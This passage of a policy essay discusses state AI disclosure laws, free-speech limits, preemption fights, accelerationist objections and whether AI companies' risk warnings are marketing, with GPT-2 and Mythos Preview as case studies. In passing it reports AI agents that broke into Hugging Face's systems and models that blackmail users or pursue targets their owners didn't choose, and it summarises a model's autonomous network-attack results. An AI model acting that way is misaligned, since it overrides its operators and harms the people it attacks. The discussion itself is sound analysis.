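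The most relevant rule for scenarios may be the ban, in all three states, on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so it could cover a chief executive's essay. This makes false claims about catastrophe slightly riskier for companies. But the ban exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a guess about 2030 fell outside that exemption. The ban also does little about scenarios that companies never publish.

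### Jobs and the economy

None of the four texts requires a company to publish economic risk scenarios. All three state laws leave job losses out of their definition of catastrophe. They also exclude losses in share value, so a stock market crash caused by AI wouldn't count as damage to property. Under the European text, a company could decide that mass unemployment is a risk to society as a whole, but unemployment isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

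New York has the clearest way to extend its rules. Its bill (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the state's new AI office consider further publication requirements if they would help with safety and transparency. To cover jobs, a regulator would have to stretch the meaning of "safety", and a company would probably challenge that in court.

American proposals on jobs mostly concern layoffs that have already happened. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would make large employers and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left empty because of it. The department would publish the totals. New York State has a more modest version. Since March 2025, it has asked employers who file a notice of mass layoffs whether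 automation was a cause.

These reports would help people judge economic scenarios. If Anthropic's extreme scenario were coming true, the totals should eventually show it. But employers have to decide whether AI caused a layoff, and the cause is often unclear. A company that cuts 500 jobs after a bad year and buys AI software in the same month could plausibly say that AI caused the cuts or that it didn't. It may blame AI to impress investors, or leave AI out to avoid angering its staff.

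The proposals also put the duty on companies that use AI, although developers know more about what the next models will do. Anthropic wants the government to require reports on customers' use of AI, which would fill part of this gap. But those reports would contain statistics about the present, and writing scenarios would remain voluntary.

### Could a government order companies to publish scenarios?

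In the United States, such an order would probably run into the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are most tolerant when a government requires businesses to state facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that clients might still owe court costs. The Court reasoned that the state was requiring only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the service.

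A risk scenario is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court whose region includes California suggest how judges might treat a law requiring one. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a rule that made online businesses report on how their products might harm children. It thought the state was probably violating the First Amendment by forcing companies to give opinions about possible harm, even though the reports would have gone to the attorney general on request and not to the public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined terms such as hate speech and misinformation.

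These rulings came early in each case, and neither concerned AI. A state could argue that preventing mass death is important enough to justify compelling speech, and judges might agree. But a law that ordered OpenAI to describe how its models could kill people, or to estimate the odds, would be much easier to challenge than one that ordered it to publish test results. SB 53 falls in between because it covers both facts, such as a model's release date and the number of incidents, and assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve a good deal of opinion.

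A cautious legislature could require companies to publish the facts that a scenario depends on, such as how often each new model misbehaves in tests, and let them decide whether to write the scenario. Outsiders could then write scenarios from the same facts. In the economists' models, requiring these facts would also work better than requiring scenarios, because people can check test results.

### Attempts to override the state laws

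The state laws may not last in their present form, because the federal government has tried several times to override state AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

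An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can press states in other ways. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans, calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

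Congress can override state laws, and in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA made the industry's argument that differing state rules are especially costly for small companies. That is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general, but a weak objection to these three, because they closely match each other and put their heaviest duties on very large companies.

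In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. In November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would set minimum federal rules and let states keep stricter ones. She may now have the votes for it, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump could still veto it, and any bill Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January has to start again.

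The difference between the two versions could matter for economic scenarios. If a court decided that "risk transparency" includes the risk of unemployment, the July text might prevent a state from making developers publish even their data on jobs. Trahan's revision would probably still let a state require this.

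## Do published warnings hold back useful progress?

Many opponents of AI laws also object to the warnings that lead politicians to propose them. They argue that AI will save lives and make people richer, so anything that frightens governments, investors or customers into slowing it down does harm. If they are right, even a well-meaning company could hurt people by publishing a risk scenario in which every step is plausible.

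### The case for speed

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out much of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He argues that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to income, and that AI will give everybody more of it, so developing AI is "a moral obligation". He compares the fear of AI to earlier panics about electric lighting, cars and radio. He concedes that a panic can begin with a legitimate concern, but thinks it inflates the concern until real problems become harder to deal with.

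Four months later, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) claimed that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". It also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, while the rest of society gets 98%. On those figures, a delay that costs developers $1 billion costs everybody else $49 billion. The public would then lose far more from a slowdown than AI companies would, which is probably the best reason to take the objection seriously.

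Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who helped found the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement. In notes published in 2022, they based the case for speed on physics, arguing that the universe tends to produce life and intelligence that capture ever more energy, that people should help this along, and that the intelligence need not be biological. Andreessen, by contrast, insists that the machines work for us. The e/acc version of the argument is much weaker. Even if physics does favour growth, it doesn't follow that growth is good for us, and readers who care whether machines replace people will want to hear about scenarios in which they do.

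Jensen Huang makes a more practical argument. He runs Nvidia, whose chips train many of the world's most powerful AI models. In January 2026, he complained that 90% of the messaging about AI was pessimistic, and said he thought "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful (quoted by TechSpot). *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he told CBS in September that frightening the public was irresponsible and that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030. He also worries that young people will skip college because they expect AI to take their jobs, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

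These arguments count against publishing only if warnings cause delay, the delay does significant harm, and the warnings are exaggerated or do too little to prevent the harm they describe.

### What would a delay cost?

Most people who warn about AI accept that delaying it would do serious harm, including Dario Amodei, who has high hopes for AI in medicine. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 500,000 more deaths (60 million × 0.1 / 12).

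This calculation assumes that delaying a model by a month delays every cure by a month. Cures usually depend on much more than the model. A drug that AI helps to design still has to go through clinical trials, which often take years, and then hospitals have to buy it. Researchers can also keep using today's models while a company holds back a more dangerous one. A month's delay could therefore lead to far fewer than 500,000 deaths, but the number would still be large if AI is anywhere near as useful as Amodei expects.

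The economic cost is just as uncertain. In the scenarios by Anthropic's economists, AI adds about twenty times as much to American GDP by 2030 in the extreme case as in the modest one, so the cost of a year's delay could vary by as much. But the extreme scenario, where delay would cost the most, also has the most unemployment. Andreessen tends to assume very powerful AI when discussing its benefits and much weaker AI when discussing its dangers. In the a16z essay, he calls AI possibly the most important thing our civilisation has created, but also says it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

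### Have warnings slowed AI down?

Published warnings are unlikely to have frightened investors away from AI in general. Nvidia sells AI chips, so its revenue is a rough guide to investment in AI. The company recently reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. Investors have also valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion despite its many warnings.

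But growth alone can't show that the warnings had no effect. Nvidia's revenue rose 106% to $96.2 billion, from about $46.7 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Suppose that without any warnings it would have risen 130%, to about $107.4 billion. The warnings would then have cost Nvidia about $11.2 billion in three months, even though its revenue more than doubled. Warnings could also encourage investment, since an investor who reads that AI could replace half of junior office workers may decide to buy shares in AI companies.

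To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare investors or firms that heard a warning with similar ones that didn't. Huang offers his view as an impression, without such a comparison. His claim also covers only investment that makes AI safer and more useful, and Nvidia's revenue doesn't show how much of the money goes to safety. It would be a little surprising, though, if warning people that AI is unsafe reduced their spending on safety.

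Warnings could slow adoption even if investors ignore them. Most American firms still weren't using AI in late 2025, and fear might be holding some of them back. In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked firms that didn't plan to use AI why not, and they most often said it didn't suit their business. This is modest evidence against the claim that warnings put firms off, though the survey is old and a nervous manager might give the same answer.

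Local opposition to data centres is a more serious obstacle. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and land use, which don't have much to do with warnings about extinction. Warnings about jobs may matter more, since residents have less reason to accept a data centre if they expect the AI it runs to replace them. Boaz Barak's story of how AI could go wrong includes a slowdown in construction for roughly this reason.

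Regulation has caused little delay in the United States so far. The state laws on catastrophic risk don't limit how fast anyone can build AI. President Trump responded to the warnings of September 2026 by rejecting calls for more regulation. Hong reports that Trump considers existing criminal and civil law sufficient and promised not to "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

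There is a stronger case that export controls have cost the industry money. In May 2025 Huang and Amodei clashed over rules restricting sales of advanced AI technology to countries such as China. TechSpot reports that Anthropic wanted tighter controls, which would have reduced Nvidia's sales. But the main reason for these controls is rivalry with China, and Andreessen's 2023 essay calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. An accelerationist could therefore support the rules that Huang opposes.

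Some delays are a company's own decision. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in September that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He presented this as day-to-day work and saw no need for a coordinated slowdown. This weakens the claim that any deceleration is a kind of murder, since even a leading opponent of coordinated slowdowns thinks some delays are worthwhile. Huang seems to agree. He said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*), but he told CBS that they shouldn't go "faster than we should".

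The accelerationists have a stronger case about the future, because some of the warnings explicitly ask for delay. Amodei wants legal limits on how fast AI is developed. If Congress passed them, it would be fair to attribute both the lost time and any gain in safety to his essays.

### Accidents, warnings and nuclear power

Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. In his manifesto, he calls the failure to build it on a large scale "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it, and says that its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power. Historians more often trace the principle to West German clean air policy in the early 1970s. The evidence better supports his view that the failure to build nuclear power did harm. Coal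 kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, so replacing a coal plant with a nuclear plant saves lives.

The history of American nuclear power doesn't show that publishing a frightening scenario was enough to stop the industry. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the worst accident it could imagine at a large reactor. The commission estimated that such an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, but considered it very unlikely. Congress responded that year by limiting the industry's liability. By the mid-1970s, electricity companies had ordered more than 200 reactors.

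The commission handled its next study worse. In the mid-1960s its experts estimated that an accident at a larger reactor could kill up to 45,000 people. The commission kept this work from the public until 1973. By then nuclear power had many organised opponents, who could correctly say that the government had hidden a damaging estimate. A company that withholds a scenario to avoid alarming people risks the same accusation.

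American orders for nuclear reactors collapsed after 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have started the decline. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, interest rates had risen, and builders kept exceeding their budgets. Warnings also contributed, because campaigners used lawsuits and political pressure to obtain stricter rules, which raised costs. After the accident, regulators added requirements for plants still under construction.

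Accidents had a clearer effect in Germany. Campaigners had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and a 2002 law set out a gradual phase-out. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives. Within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany had shut eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the rest. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because of pollution from the fossil-fuel plants that replaced the reactors.

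The campaigners' arguments had hardly changed between 2010 and 2011, so the accident best explains the timing. But France kept its reactors running after the same accident. Decades of warnings had probably made German voters readier to give up nuclear power after an accident, even one on the other side of the world.

The comparison with nuclear campaigners gives AI companies a reason to be careful about tone, but it is a poor argument for not publishing warnings. If serious accidents cause the longest delays, a warning that prevents one could protect useful progress. The nuclear campaigners also mostly wanted to close the industry, whereas the AI companies that publish scenarios want to keep building AI. We don't know whether the public will respond to the companies as it did to the campaigners.

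### Are the warnings exaggerated?

The journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang answered that the number wasn't based on science or research. Scribner notes that Hinton had told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". Huang is right about the number, but nobody has a scientific method for arriving at 0% either. Huang's own estimate of 0% also covers only the end of the world in 2030, while Evan Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade.

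Huang adds that the doomers' track record is "horrible". But nobody could build a good record by predicting human extinction, because no one would survive to confirm a correct prediction. Their predictions about smaller events, such as AI agents that attack targets nobody chose, would be a fairer test.

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen asks for a testable hypothesis and some way of knowing when we are getting into danger. This is a fair demand, and scenarios without dates or probabilities still fail to meet it. But his reason for dismissing hostile AI is poor. He argues that AI has no goals and won't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have wanted nothing, but they still broke into another company's systems. Engineers don't need to settle whether an AI system is alive to test whether it pursues targets its owner didn't choose.

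Andreessen also argues that technology never destroys jobs overall, because when machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. He is right that this has happened repeatedly, but it can take longer than a displaced worker can wait. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the economy booms while many people are still looking for work. Andreessen also expects a "material utopia" if AI replaces all human labour, since prices would fall almost to zero and spending power would soar, but this would do little for someone who has no wages and owns no shares.

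He accepts one danger, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he proposes to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. Zuckerberg also relies partly on existing law, saying that companies face "significant liability" if their systems cause harm, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Liability gives companies a good incentive to prevent harms they can pay for. The incentive is much weaker for a botnet on the scale that Amodei fears, which could bankrupt all but the largest companies, and liability would be useless if humanity went extinct.

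Defence works better if defenders know what threats to expect. A bank or a vaccine laboratory can use a scenario of AI misuse to decide what to protect, so Andreessen's own plan gives companies a reason to publish some scenarios. Zuckerberg wants companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and he says this would make AI safer. The public can't judge that advice unless someone publishes an explanation of what could go wrong with self-improvement.

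### When does publishing pay?

Publishing a scenario is worth it if:

fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > years of delay × yearly benefit lost

The rule counts only the harms and benefits that publication causes. It excludes any slowdown in AI that would have happened anyway, and any file backups that hospitals had already made.

Suppose AI is worth $2.6 trillion a year to the American economy, roughly what it adds by 2030 in the substantial scenario. A company publishes a scenario in which AI agents build a botnet and do $500 billion of damage, and the resulting alarm delays all the benefits of AI by one week. The delay costs $50 billion ($2.6 trillion / 52). Publishing breaks even if it lowers the chance of the attack by 10 percentage points, say from 15% to 5%, because 10% of $500 billion is $50 billion. One essay is unlikely to do so much, so on these numbers publishing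 does more harm than good, as accelerationists argue.

Now suppose that the attack would also lead frightened governments to freeze AI for two years, much as Fukushima led Germany to close reactors. The freeze would cost another $5.2 trillion, and a warning that prevented the attack would prevent the freeze too. The table shows how this changes the answer, and adds a case in which the harm is human extinction, counting each of eight billion lives as worth $1 million. (American regulators use a much higher value.)

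| Illustrative harm | Size of the harm | Fall in probability needed to justify a one-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | $500 billion | 10 percentage points |
| Botnet, then a two-year freeze on AI | $5.7 trillion | 0.9 percentage points |
| Human extinction | $8,000 trillion | 0.0006 percentage points, or 1 in 160,000 |

The botnet case with the freeze should interest techno-optimists most. Someone who cares only about progress could favour publishing a warning in this case, because the two years lost to the freeze matter much more to them than the $500 billion of direct damage.

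We should be suspicious of the result for extinction, because almost any scenario that ends in extinction would pass, however implausible, and nobody can measure a change in probability of 1 in 160,000. A warning might also raise the risk, for instance by provoking a ban like the one in Barak's story. Andreessen fears that panic in the West would let China win. If a warning did raise the probability of harm, then the larger the harm, the stronger the case against publishing.

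The two sides agree most about the yearly benefit, which both Huang and Amodei expect to be enormous. They disagree about how likely the harm is, and therefore about how much a warning could reduce it. Huang gives some of these disasters no chance, so the left side of the rule is zero for those disasters. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should slow down.

How much delay a scenario causes depends largely on what its author asks people to do. Asking hospitals to keep offline backups delays nothing, so any reduction in risk outweighs the lost progress. Slowing all AI research would have to prevent far more harm to be worthwhile. This comparison also ignores who gains and who loses, since a patient who dies waiting for a cure doesn't benefit from a safer world ten years later.

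### Techno-optimists who want warnings

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto with a 10,000-word essay called "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). He agrees with much of the case for developing technology quickly. According to ForkLog, he argued that delaying technology does great harm and illustrated this with a chart of life expectancy. Life expectancy dipped during the world wars and China's Great Leap Forward, but better food and medicine raised it by much more over the century.

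Buterin's essay compares three views of technology, which he also discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Opponents of technology think the past was safe and the future is dangerous. Accelerationists think the past was dangerous and the future is bright. Buterin agrees that the past was dangerous but thinks the future could go several ways, some of them bad. He therefore wants people to choose the direction of technological progress as well as its speed. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he restated his worry that superintelligent AI could bring doom or permanently disempower humanity if people build it the wrong way. He proposes speeding up defensive technologies more than those that help us cause harm.

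Buterin's approach answers part of the accelerationist objection. A scenario about an engineered plague could lead investors to fund vaccines and air filters, which might speed up useful progress. But many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws, such as Mythos Preview, helps whoever uses it first. Amazon also rejects the choice between progress and safety, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, but it asks only that companies release models when they are ready and safe. Buterin's version is more useful because it helps people decide what to build.

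Jack Clark of Anthropic also calls himself a technological optimist. In his October 2025 essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", he recalls being scared as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom. When he turned on the light, he saw only objects such as clothes on a chair. He thinks that when we turn on the light today, we see real creatures, meaning AI systems that nobody fully understands. The metaphor adds no evidence, and Andreessen would probably say that Clark is wrong to treat a machine as an animal.

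Clark's advice is better than his metaphor. He wants people in his field to spend less time persuading the public of particular disaster stories and more time listening to the public's worries. He also wants the public to force companies to release data on those worries, such as AI's effects on jobs and evidence of misaligned behaviour. Accelerationists have little reason to object, because the data could reassure people as well as frighten them, for instance if it showed that AI is destroying few jobs. Even so, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to the essay by accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators.

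## Are the warnings marketing or a bid for favourable rules?

Sacks wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He meant that the company was frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would burden its smaller rivals. Other critics say the warnings are marketing, or that they distract from harm AI is already doing. Any one of these accusations could be true of a company without the others being true.

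### Do warnings sell AI?

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021, according to Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. It means criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its technology and turns them into warnings. For example, a critic who warns that Meta can make people buy anything is repeating what Meta would like its investors to believe. Vinsel was complaining about outside critics, but AI companies are accused of writing criti-hype about themselves.

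Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends it, because an AI able to wipe out civilisation sounds more than capable of answering your emails. He accepts that the risks can be real. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, makes a similar point in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, where he says that a technology that could destroy the world sounds very valuable to investors.

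This seems right for warnings about what AI can do, but less so for warnings that it might disobey. A security team may want to buy a model that finds software flaws better than people do, but nobody wants one that blackmails its users. Sacks himself has written that the market "already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways", which gives good reason to doubt that loss-of-control scenarios attract customers. Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies seem to prefer cheerful messages in paid advertising, though they may hope that investors draw other conclusions from the frightening warnings.

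Newport makes a harsher charge in *Dear AI Companies*, calling Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* "doom trolling". He compares it to Ford publishing a glossy report on how its pickup trucks might burst into flames, then explaining that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop building AI at once, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

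Newport leaves out Amodei's answer, that a careful company can make AI safer than it would otherwise be. That belief may be wrong or self-serving, but it isn't cynical. Newport's comparison with carmakers also supports disclosure, because American law requires carmakers to report safety defects to the government. But the law requires them to fix the defects too, and Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how to fix all the defects in its own products.

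### Do they distract from present harm?

A company facing lawsuits may prefer to talk about future risks. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Amodei's January essay does not include copyright among its five dangers.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists assume the people who build AI know best. Academics can make the same mistake. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's 2024 complaint that researchers who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention instead of what is hurting people now.

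The charge that warnings distract from present harms fits extinction much better than it fits job losses or cyberattacks, which are already present concerns. Survey experiments have found little sign that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms, but they can't show how lawmakers would have spent their time without the warnings.

### Who gains from regulation?

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two groups had supported bans on selling alcohol. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted to sell illegal alcohol without competition from shops. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI (Fortune, 2023). In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). The comparison doesn't show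 that the worriers are wrong, since alcohol was harmful whoever profited from the ban. The same person can also worry sincerely and stand to profit, and this may well be true of Amodei.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how rules could help a large company. An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. If it cost $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of a start-up's $20 million annual revenue, but only 0.01% of a large company's $50 billion.

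However, the state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and this audit would cost those developers less than 1% of their revenue. Amodei rejected Sacks's accusation in October 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He pointed out in a public statement that California's law spares small companies and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. His argument is stronger than Sacks's when applied to the laws that exist.

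Sacks has a better case against a system in which the government must approve each model. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry and never approved a new major national airline in 40 years. Sam Altman proposed something similar to the Senate in May 2023, a federal agency that would license the most capable models.

A legal limit on the pace of AI development could also protect the leading companies. According to Townhall, Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If only Anthropic and OpenAI paused for four months, Meta would catch up. If a law slowed everyone equally, they would keep their lead and could spend less to defend it. But a company that sincerely feared the risks would want the same law, because a rival's model could be as dangerous as its own. We therefore can't tell from Amodei's support for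 legal limits whether Anthropic is sincere or protecting its lead.

In September 2026 Sacks proposed a test, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes. He said that if Anthropic and OpenAI are frightened, they should slow down without asking for an antitrust waiver or a system of approvals. If they refuse, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. But a company might refuse because it sincerely expects a less careful rival to overtake it. Sacks also argues that slowing down would be good business, since it would reduce the companies' legal liability and please their customers. If he is right, slowing down wouldn't prove a company's sincerity either.

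The critics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* notes that Sacks is a venture capitalist who has invested in large technology companies. Ng, who openly supports open-source AI, sensibly prefers to argue about what a policy would do, because other people's motives are hard to guess.

A Townhall article presents it as suspicious that some of Anthropic's investors also fund groups that want AI regulated. The conflict of interest is real, but the article wrongly says that Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round. Jaan Tallinn led it, and he had helped found a research centre on extinction risks in 2012, nine years before that investment, so his stake in Anthropic can't explain why he began to worry.

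### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a fairly coherent page of text. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) calls this an experiment and says the company was not sure it was the right decision. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote it.

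OpenAI gained a lot of attention by withholding GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to release the model, describes a flurry of media coverage about AI that was "too dangerous to release". Jeremy Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that some researchers thought OpenAI's purpose was to get attention. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to sell, but its announcement ended by inviting job applications. EFF, a digital rights group, did not settle whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

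OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November. By then researchers had tested some of the company's fears. A team at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

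Withholding the model can't explain all of this, since *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full version. The announcement may even have prompted people to consider misusing the model. OpenAI's monitors did find some discussion of misuse, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) links to the media attention after the February announcement.

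Parmy Olson concludes in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that nothing followed OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 except greater intrigue about the company's work. That is fair, and OpenAI was wrong, or at least much too early, about that model. But the kind of harm it warned of was real and came with later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its newer models, though without reaching many people.

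### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more specific claim in April 2026, when *Project Glasswing* said that the company's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

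The restriction had commercial benefits. Anthropic drew attention to its best model while preparing to sell shares, and some of the world's largest companies began using it. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, which cost it less than that because it was giving away its own product, and it planned to charge them afterwards. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. But it gave up nine weeks of sales to everyone else. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, on 9 June it released a successor, Claude Fable 5, which passes risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a different model.

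Independent tests have supported much of what Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos Preview's abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up from earlier ones. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the tests don't show whether the model could break into a well-run bank.

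Sceptics have mostly disputed how unusual the model was. Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis when he showed them the flawed code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he had told the models where to look and given them hints. Finding a flaw in a few lines is much easier than finding it among millions. Fort replied that AISLE's full system has discovered new flaws in heavily protected software without such help. He may be right, but AISLE sells a competing service, and its system includes a lot of human expertise.

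A better objection, mentioned in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its launch did not cause a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger, though safeguards and early repairs may also have helped. GPT-5.5 undermines any suggestion that only Anthropic had such a model, but Anthropic had said from the start that others would soon have one. The Glasswing warning therefore holds up much better than the one about GPT-2. Testers could confirm the model's ability and maintainers could confirm the flaws it found, but nobody has measured how much harm a general release would have done.

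### Can a self-interested warning be true?

People with no AI model to sell have given similar warnings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Ball mentions both, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the industry imposed the story of extinction. Independent experts can still have incentives, such as attention or book sales, and many of them disagree with Hinton. Bostrom's and Hinton's warnings also support the general claim of danger, not the details of any company's scenario.

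Altman warned about superhuman AI in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, so his warnings did not begin as marketing for its products. But an early warning can also help raise money. OpenAI recruited its first donors and researchers partly by promising to develop AI more safely than others would.

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a danger is real, and that a company would warn you 90% of the time if it were real and, because warnings help it sell, 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning would raise your estimate to 39% (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42)). If the speaker had nothing to sell and was just as likely to warn you of a real danger, but gave false alarms only 10% of the time, the warning would raise your estimate to 79% (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07)). If the company would warn you whether or not the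 danger was real, your estimate should stay at 30%, and the company's profit is not a reason to lower it.

### How to tell a sincere warning

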